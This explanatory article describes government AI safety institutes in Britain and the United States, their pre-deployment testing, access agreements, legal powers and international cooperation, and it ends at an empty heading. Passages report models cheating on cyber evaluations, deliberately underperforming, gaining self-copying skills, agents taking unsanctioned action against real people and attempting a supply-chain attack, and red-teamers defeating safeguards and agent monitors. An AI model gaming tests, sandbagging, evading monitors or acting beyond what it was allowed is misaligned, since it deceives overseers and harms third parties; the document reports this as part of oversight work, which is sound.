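# AI safety institutes and direct technical cooperation between AI regulators

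## What AI safety institutes do and how they can work together

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now have one or a similar body. Official names differ and keep changing. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The European Commission's AI Office does similar work and is also a regulator. Most institutes have no power to give companies orders. They test models that developers choose to give them, report the results to the developers and their own governments, and exchange methods, findings and staff with institutes abroad, often without involving a foreign ministry.

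The British and American governments announced their institutes around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The UK institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 but remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). The Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and CAISI became CAISSI in October 2026.

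### Why governments test AI models

A developer knows more about its new model than anybody outside the company, and it has a financial interest in the release. Governments that wanted an independent assessment had to build the capacity to make one. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document of November 2023, gives the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. A year later, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gave more practical reasons for government testing. An outside team can check a company's claims without sharing its interest in the result, and it may find weaknesses that the company's own testers missed. A state body can also design tests using sensitive information about likely attackers and their methods, which private testers would rarely see.

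Early results gave governments some cause for concern. The AI Safety Institute (2024) put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. Users got past one model's safeguards immediately with simple prompts and obtained help with a task that had both peaceful and harmful uses. By May 2026, the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). These findings show that a skilled team can defeat a safeguard, but measuring how much extra harm an ordinary attacker could do with a model's help is harder and requires different tests.

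Most of this work concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration described them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) uses the declaration to define what the institutes mean by safety. The declaration's description of frontier models is relative, so a model can drop out of the category within months without changing. It is also hard to apply to a model that nobody outside the company has seen. The UK institute used the computing power used in training as a rough guide and conceded that this could miss dangerous systems. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs security agencies to set a classified threshold for hacking ability, above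 which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Iris Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the order contains no public definition of the term.

### How a pre-deployment test runs

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. Time is short, so the UK institute does much of the work before the model arrives. As staff explained in *Early lessons*, they design the tasks, fix the scoring rules and draft the format of the final report, and reviewers approve all of this before anyone uses the model. The institute gives each company and each exercise a code name and shares the details only with a list of named people.

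The developer then gives the testers access to the model. Testers want much more access than an ordinary customer gets. They ask for a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and for the ability to switch off other safeguards and fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen material). If a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, testers learn little about what it could explain to someone who had broken its safeguards. In May 2026 CAISI reported that developers frequently supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

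Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send queries and read the answers, sometimes together with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives testers everything, including the network's internal activity. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access would reduce false negatives, cases in which a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. They acknowledge that grey-box data can let an outsider work out a model's size and design, and that company staff have to spend time supervising the evaluators. They think that safeguards from other industries, such as temporary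 accounts and audit trails, can keep those risks manageable.

The test tasks range from cheap to very expensive. Question sets are at the cheap end, with a second language model marking the answers against a rubric written by experts. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for instance, the model must break into a target computer and find a hidden string of text, so scoring is automatic. In red-teaming, human specialists spend long periods probing the model's abilities and safeguards. An uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search, and it comes closest to measuring how much the model improves a real attacker's chances.

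In October 2024 the UK institute was piloting tiered testing that began with automated tests and moved to slower ones if the results were worrying. The light tier took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. The standard tier, which included some manual probing, took one to two weeks for the tests alone, and the most intensive tier took several weeks. Developers do not always allow that much time. Charnock and colleagues found evaluation periods ranging from no time before release to more than 20 working days, and they note that the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A full uplift study could not be completed in that time.

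A low score is also hard to interpret, because better prompts, extra tools or more computing time may bring out an ability that the first attempt missed. Testers can seldom be sure they have found the full extent of a model's ability. A high score may reflect cheating. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For these reasons testers compare each result with a baseline, usually the performance of human experts, novices or earlier models.

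After testing a system, the institute reports to the developer, ideally before release, so that the company can strengthen its safeguards. The company then decides how to respond. In its statement of February 2024, the AI Safety Institute said that it did not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback, would not label any system "safe" and was not responsible for release decisions. It planned to publish only a selection of its results.

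### Evaluators and regulators

A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. An evaluator tests and advises but cannot compel anyone. The UK institute described itself in the same statement as "not a regulator" and as a secondary check on the developers' own work. Its American counterpart is also an evaluator. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. The EU AI Office is the main exception, because it enforces the European Union's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models.

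This pattern arose partly because most governments had no AI law to enforce. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (May 2024), governments outside the European Union and China declined to write binding rules for advanced AI, and several founded institutes instead. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised the British government access to their models ahead of release even before the Bletchley summit, so a body without legal powers had these commitments to work with from the start.

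Araujo and colleagues add reasons why a government might prefer an evaluator even if it could create a regulator. A body that imposes penalties needs procedures to guarantee fairness, which slow it down in a field that changes every few months. Regulation also draws political opposition, and a small technical team without regulatory duties can recruit researchers and talk to companies more easily. But they also say that a single agency with both the expertise and the powers might write better rules, and that a comfortable voluntary relationship with companies could reduce support for having any rules.

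The weak point of the evaluator model is that developers can refuse access. Araujo and colleagues mention press reports from April 2024, which the UK institute denied, that companies were failing to give it the access it sought. They suppose that companies cooperate partly because they expect tougher enforcement if they do not, though that pressure works only while a law looks likely. The US and UK governments both kept testing voluntary in 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August. The same month, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the British voluntary system and declined to rule out legislation (*UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, eWeek, 2026). A country can also keep its evaluator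 separate from its regulators but have them work together. In *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute*, Lundie (2025) expected the Australian institute to lend its technical skill to existing regulators.

### The first wave

When Araujo and colleagues published their study in October 2024, seven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or a similar body. They called the British, American and Japanese institutes a "first wave" because all three grew out of the Bletchley process and resembled each other. All three were technical institutions inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, but they had no general responsibility for AI policy and no regulatory powers. The bodies in Canada, Singapore and France were too new or too different to classify, and the EU AI Office differed because it had regulatory powers.

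The study describes three functions of AI safety institutes, all of which involved safety evaluations. The institutes did research, mostly practical work on how to measure what models can do. They contributed to standards, with Japan surveying test methods and the United States drafting guidelines. They also cooperated with companies and with each other. The work was divided unevenly, and only the UK institute had published substantial evaluation work. The US institute had detailed plans and about a dozen staff, and the Japanese institute intended to adopt methods from abroad.

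The challenges the study identified have dated less than some of its description of the institutes. Some critics said that a narrow focus on safety tests neglected bias and fairness, while others said it hampered innovation. Institutes risked duplicating the work of standards organisations and, as more countries founded them, each other's work. They also depended on the companies they were examining and risked adopting those companies' views. To reduce duplication, the study suggests that each country specialise, but it concedes that this would make it harder to share information, particularly between an institute that only does research and one that sits inside a regulator.

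The institutes' mandates have since become less alike. CAISI's published tasks still include testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but now also include opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring US "dominance" of international standards. Its foreign partners are therefore dealing with a body that both collaborates on science and promotes American industry.

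### Channels and legal instruments

Institutes can cooperate through a technical channel, meaning direct contact between specialist agencies. In July 2026 the UK institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and members of the Network met in Seoul to compare evaluation practice. According to NIST, the UK institute and CAISI had earlier worked together to find security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, which the companies then fixed. Some of what institutes share is public, such as Inspect, the free software in which the UK institute writes its tests. A foreign team can use it to run compatible tests without any agreement.

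The diplomatic channel runs through heads of government, ministers, foreign ministries or international organisations. It includes summits and talks between ministers over who may have access to what. It is slower and more exposed to politics than direct cooperation between specialists, but only politicians can commit a whole government. The two channels depend on each other, since specialists can do little together if their governments object, and ministers need specialists to work out the substance of an agreement.

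Cooperation also needs a formal basis, such as a treaty or a memorandum of understanding. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. It can take years to negotiate, and in many countries the legislature has to approve it. A memorandum of understanding records what two bodies intend to do and normally creates no legal obligations. Agencies can often sign one themselves, and either side can let it lapse.

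Laws or contracts often forbid officials from disclosing information that companies gave them in confidence. A memorandum cannot lift a statutory ban, so two agencies that have signed one may still be unable to exchange confidential files. An information gateway is a legal provision that lifts such a ban by permitting a public body to pass confidential information to another body, in this case a foreign one, usually for stated purposes and under conditions of secrecy.

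An evaluator can often rely on the developer's consent instead. The UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in 2024, and shared its results with the US institute. But Araujo and colleagues expected companies to resist letting sensitive data circulate freely among many governments, because each additional recipient could leak it.

### Six questions about any institute

How far an institute can cooperate depends on the answers to six questions.

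1. Who hosts the body? The first-wave institutes began in a science ministry in Britain, a standards agency in the United States and an information-technology agency in Japan. The host influences the budget and the priorities, and a reorganisation of government can move an institute overnight.

2. What law does it rest on? The EU AI Office enforces a statute. Where no statute fixes an institute's mission, a minister can rewrite it, as the US Secretary of Commerce did in 2025.

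3. Can it compel? This separates regulators from evaluators, and it determines what happens when a developer says no.

4. How does it get models? The usual route is a voluntary access agreement, by which a developer lets an institute test its models without a legal duty to do so. Microsoft announced such agreements with both the American and the British institutes in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Open-weight models, whose developers publish them for anyone to download, need no agreement. CAISI assessed one of these, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026.

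5. What may it tell foreigners? The AI Security Institute lists informing allied governments about new capabilities and risks among its tasks. A general conclusion travels easily. Raw results, test questions and access to the model itself may each need someone's permission.

6. Who can overrule it? This may be a minister at home, the developer or a foreign government. In September 2026, as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* recounts, there were reports that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from outside testers until US authorities had judged them secure. Narayan announced in October that the UK institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* about access to frontier systems, he said that a country relying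 on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any outcome was.

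## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute began as a temporary team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government gave £100 million in 2023 to build expertise in advanced AI inside the British state. Sunak later told the New York Times, in an interview republished by The Indian Express, that he had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year and that the pace of progress had surprised even them. On 2 November 2023, ministers announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the taskforce would become a permanent institute. It kept its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and its outside advisers. Parliament passed no law to create it. By February 2024 the institute had taken on 23 more researchers and begun testing models before their release.

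### Changes of name and host

Ministers have changed both the institute's remit and its host since 2023. At the launch, the government listed risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of human control over AI. The institute then belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the minister in charge of DSIT, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, DSIT ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. It put weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse at the centre of the institute's work, and added a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse.

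Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and its later publications partly support that. After the renaming, it still published research on whether chatbots misinform voters and how they shift political opinions, as well as a pilot study of AI's effect on office productivity. The renaming seems to have affected the institute's partnerships more than its research, by tying it more closely to the police, defence and intelligence parts of government.

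The second, larger change came in July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT and divided its work among other departments. The UK government's official statement, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which contains 10 Downing Street, a new AI Taskforce and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve him and his ministers. Some descriptions place the institute in this new office, but the official statement names only the Cabinet Office. The Institute for Government, a think tank, says that both are responsible for AI. On 12 October the AI Security Institute's homepage still described it as a directorate of DSIT. The same day, the Cabinet Office and the institute jointly issued *Britain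 steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), so the move had taken effect and the homepage was out of date.

The institute can now take its findings directly to the prime minister. On 30 November, Prime Minister Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he based the warning partly on conversations with the institute and asked it to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the risks. But no statute protects the institute if a prime minister dislikes its findings.

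### Money, staff and leadership

In its accounts for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) set aside £240 million for the institute over the four financial years from 2026–27. The average of £60 million a year is roughly in line with the £66 million a year that the AI Security Institute reported in mid-2026. The autumn 2026 Budget added another £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. If all the new money falls within the same four years, the average will rise to £90 million. The American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which matters because large agent tests use a lot of computing time.

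The institute employs about 200 people, including more than 100 technical staff. Below the most senior level, salaries go up to £145,000 a year. That is high for the British civil service but far below what AI companies offer, and some employees gave up pay packages worth millions to join.

British departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition, but section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring, to make exceptions. The institute approached the commission in 2024 because the specialists it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, called "class approvals". The commission sets conditions for a type of role, such as several technical and behavioural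 interviews, and the institute may then hire a limited number of people who meet them. The commission monitors the appointments and has raised the limit as its confidence has grown.

These exceptions last for a fixed period. For example, the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing approved for 24 months. Staff speak of a "tour of duty" in government. The arrangement brings in people with recent experience of the companies, but the institute has to keep replacing or reappointing them, and some may go back to firms whose models they tested. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined.

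Two people of equal rank run the institute. According to *Director AISI*, a June 2026 Civil Service job advertisement, the Chief Research Officer leads on science and technical work, and the Director leads on policy, national security and operations. The Director also decides what Britain should seek from international cooperation on AI safety and represents the country abroad, work that a foreign ministry might otherwise do. Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director when the government advertised the post. The institute's advisory board includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

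### Testing by agreement

The institute had voluntary access agreements with all the major frontier developers by mid-2026, according to DSIT. Some companies have let it examine their internal monitors as well as their unreleased models. In July 2026 the institute described its specialists' attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own agents, which an outsider could hardly do without the companies' help.

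Accounts differ on how far this openness goes. The institute says that close collaboration gives it privileged access to companies' development approaches. The New York Times report in The Indian Express, based on a visit in spring 2026, says that the institute's researchers are not told how developers train and create the leading models. Both may be true if companies discuss their safety methods but keep their training data and techniques secret. That secrecy would make it harder for testers to work out why a model behaves as it does.

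The companies get free security testing from the institute's skilled red team. In spring 2026 the team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said the companies try to fix such problems and then report back. The institute can then test the repaired system, so one evaluation can involve several rounds of attack and repair.

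The institute makes only part of its work public. In April 2026 it published its findings on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model. Other results go only to certain companies and government agencies. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that findings also inform contacts with foreign counterparts. Staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion article in Mint. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a way to break a safeguard would show others how to do it, but it means that outsiders can seldom tell whether a finding changed a model's release.

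### What the testing has produced

By the end of the 2025–26 financial year, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of this work. The institute found that models completed 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. In 2025 it tested the first model able to complete tasks intended for experts with more than ten years' experience. It also found that success rates on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when testers prompted them to.

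These results measure what models can do under test conditions, and they went out of date quickly. By spring 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The institute also found that open-weight models were catching up with models that companies keep on their own servers. On cyber tasks, they were 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025, but by summer 2026 recent ones were only 4 to 7 months behind. A hacking ability that the institute finds in an unreleased model may therefore be freely available within half a year, and no access agreement will then control who uses it.

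It is harder to say how much the testing has improved safety. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March, Britain's AI minister credited the institute with finding a large number of vulnerabilities (Narayan, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* puts the number found before release in the dozens (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). These counts suggest that the work has practical value, but they do not measure how much harder the repaired systems became to misuse.

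Testing can itself cause harm. The AI Security Institute disclosed in its 2026 *Incident Report* that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute deliberately tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. A later post examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). The institute changed its security arrangements and acknowledged on 1 October that work remained. It deserves credit for disclosing the incident promptly, but companies hand over unreleased models with reduced safeguards partly because they trust the institute to contain them, and a second such incident could damage that trust.

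### Software, an overseas office and the Network

The institute's most widely used product is probably Inspect, which it released in spring 2024. Inspect handles jobs that every evaluator would otherwise have to program separately, such as giving a model tools, holding a long conversation with it and having a second model grade its answers. The institute later added a library of ready-made tests, sandboxes in which agents can run without reaching other systems, and a tool for searching the long records that agents produce. In June 2026 it released more of the software it uses for its own evaluations.

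The AI Security Institute says that governments, companies and academics use Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that its users include several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States. This has given Britain a good deal of influence with little diplomatic effort. If two institutes write their tests in the same software, each can rerun the other's tests and check whether a surprising result comes from the model or from the test setup. But a team abroad still needs the developer's permission to use Inspect on an unreleased model.

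In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. That month it published the interim version of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Bengio chaired and the institute coordinated. It has since signed agreements with counterparts including Canada's and Australia's, and it has tested models jointly with the US institute.

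Britain also coordinates the Network, though this gives it no authority over other members. The institute helps specialists from different countries agree on methods and publishes their conclusions. In February and July 2026, after meetings of the Network, it set out what members had agreed about how to test models and which questions remained open. On 30 November Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries that want to check the safety of frontier models. He also said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. With about 200 staff, it may struggle to do this while keeping up with new models.

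### The debate over legal powers

In early December 2026 the institute still had no legal power to demand a model. The closest proposal under discussion is a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and health care. On 12 October Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, objected that he had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and more detailed rules to follow.

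Commentators disagree about how much power the clause gives. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and punish those that refuse. On this reading, a developer could come under the bill because an energy company uses its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information after an incident in which somebody has lost "oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller, whose company sells security products, considers that too weak because it would not cover near misses. He also reports that when MPs debated the bill in late November, the minister could not immediately give an example of what the clause would cover. Much will depend on the detailed rules. Both writers describe a power for the government, and a power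 to investigate incidents would not by itself give the institute early access to models.

The government also plans to restrict international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). This excludes Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India, which all have AI safety institutes. The restriction might not affect what developers share voluntarily, but it is an early sign that legal powers to collect information come with legal limits on sharing it abroad.

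In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee would keep the institute as a technical adviser and create a separate regulator. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training and delay or prohibit a release. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept. The weaknesses the committee found include the lack of any statutory power to access models. It also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

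In September, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a more radical proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would ban systems capable of overpowering or evading the authorities and provide for monitoring of the resources needed to build them. It is a private member's bill, and such bills seldom become law without government support.

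The argument for legally requiring companies to give the institute access is that they may stop giving it voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute lost access to some new American models for 17 days in autumn 2026, after the White House asked companies to withhold them, and conclude that it can no longer take privileged access for granted. The episode shows the danger clearly, but it is an awkward argument for a British statute because the obstacle was a request from the companies' own government. If British law had required OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over the same models, they would have faced contradictory demands and would probably have obeyed the United States, where they have their headquarters and most of their staff. Britain could have threatened to keep the models off its market, but it has no comparable developer of its own, so carrying out the threat would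 have left it without a domestic substitute.

Smith treats this dependence as the main objection to new powers. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. The small difference suggests that regulation may add to delays, but Britain had delays without any general AI law, so some must have other causes. The figures alone are not enough to estimate how much delay a British testing duty would add.

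The argument about trust is harder to dismiss. Companies have given the institute models with reduced safeguards, shown it their internal monitors and responded to its findings in the short time before a release. A legal duty could secure a copy of the model, but a law requiring this kind of help would be much harder to write. Lawyers might have to approve each exchange, and a company might supply only what the statute required. But a voluntary system cannot compel a developer to cooperate, and the institute may hesitate to criticise a company in public if it relies on that company for future access.

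The committee's plan would avoid part of this conflict by giving the power to a different body. Most testing could remain voluntary, with a regulator able to step in when a company refused. Developers might still be less candid with the institute if its findings could lead the regulator to block a release, so the law would have to specify what information the two bodies could share. With those limits set, a reserve power seems better than relying on goodwill alone, though it would do little about reluctance from the US government.

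### Proposals for a wider role

In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that if Britain cannot guarantee early access, the institute could do more work that does not depend on it. They would like the institute to support the British market in AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for the people who buy or use them. Inspect could become the industry's common software, which would lower costs for new firms. The institute would also help define what a firm must be able to do before it may test AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which approves testing and certification bodies, would certify the firms that qualify. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that the British industry could reach nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

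Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to lead research on a few neglected problems, including how to verify that an AI developer is keeping to a rule or an agreement, and how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. The institute would work with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. They think the institute could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. The government is interested in at least part of this. Narayan suggested in October that Britain could combine its testing expertise with its experience in chip design to develop verification technology, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

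Neither proposal is simple. Supporting an industry would go beyond the institute's present remit, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept, and would need a political decision. It would also give the institute, which is supposed to judge AI systems impartially, an interest in the success of British testing firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical staff and say the institute should not become a funder of research, though to some extent it already is one. Its Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems behave as intended, had raised £27 million with its partners by February 2026 and chosen 60 projects to fund.

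## The US institute and its changing mandate

Like its British counterpart, the American institute has no statutory basis, and its mandate has changed repeatedly since 2023. It began under President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed federal agencies to prepare for advanced AI and required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Within days, the Commerce Department announced the institute and placed it in NIST, the department's agency for measurement and technical standards.

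### A home in a standards agency

NIST had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, and the National Law Review describes NIST as the traditional home of AI benchmarks and standards. The Commerce Department could open an office there without a new law from Congress. NIST cannot fine anyone, so companies could discuss a model's weaknesses with its staff at little legal risk.

But NIST cannot make anyone cooperate either. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts the AI institute, whose findings are not binding, with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards.

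The institute also started small, with an initial $10 million and about a dozen staff by autumn 2024. Its funding has hardly grown, and Congress provided up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Associated Press puts its budget at about an eighth of the UK institute's. By August 2026, even OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, was asking policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

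### The change of mandate in 2025

In 2024 the institute signed a memorandum with the UK institute. That August it signed its first testing agreements with developers (Anthropic and OpenAI). President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, an online wiki. This ended the developers' duty to report test results, but the institute and its agreements remained in place.

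The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, was able to change the institute's purpose on his own. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the new name, CAISI, and a new list of tasks. In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute would now concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American AI with that of rival countries, track the adoption of foreign systems, and look for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system) in models from adversaries.

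The institute's task of opposing burdensome foreign regulation also dates from this list, and it complicates technical work with partners abroad. A reliable way to measure a model's hacking ability is useful to a fellow evaluator, but a foreign regulator could also use it to justify restrictions on an American product. The task was still on NIST's page about the institute in late November 2026, after the institute's latest change of name, with "SI" in place of "AI".

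In the 2025 list, Lutnick made the institute the leader of unclassified evaluations, which left room for the security agencies to lead the classified ones. This restriction became more important later.

### Agreements with developers

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies with agreements to five. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to bring them into line with Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies these as the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI did not say in the announcement which terms had changed.

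The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. They also allow testing in classified facilities, so the institute's work was already moving closer to that of the security agencies. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that the institute convenes from several agencies.

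The more than 40 evaluations that CAISI reported at the same time include work done both before and after release, so the total is not a count of unreleased models examined. It does show that voluntary access produced a steady flow of work despite the small budget.

The institute also has agreements with bodies other than developers. NIST lists a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. Under the memorandum, the institute helps evaluate AI that federal agencies may buy. The institute also tests open-weight models, and in April 2026 it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

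### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. The Trump administration then argued for weeks over how involved the government should be in such releases. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the same day Anthropic expanded access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

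The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives three bodies 60 days to design a testing system: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the military's electronic intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They must consult several White House officials and the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. The order does not mention the AI institute by name.

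The system begins with a classified benchmark of what a model can do in cyber operations. The agencies use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate.

The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The list does not include Commerce or NIST, which the agencies have to consult on the design of the system.

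A participating developer can ask the government to assess a model still under development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get the model well before the public does. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR adds that the draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation.

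The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let organisations that run critical infrastructure find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get such help. It contains no criteria for choosing partners, although early access to a powerful model could be very valuable to a company.

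The last part of the section states that the section does not authorize compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer can therefore refuse to submit a model, and the order does not stop it from releasing one that the NSA has designated. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government, so a developer worried about leaks would have to rely on a separate agreement or other law.

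The analysis on Mondaq suggests that participation could become nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damaging its reputation and drawing the attention of national security officials. The government also has powers outside the order. In June, after Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon over its models, the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions. These affected the company for a time, according to the Financial Express. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model would have that episode in mind.

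### The unpublished framework

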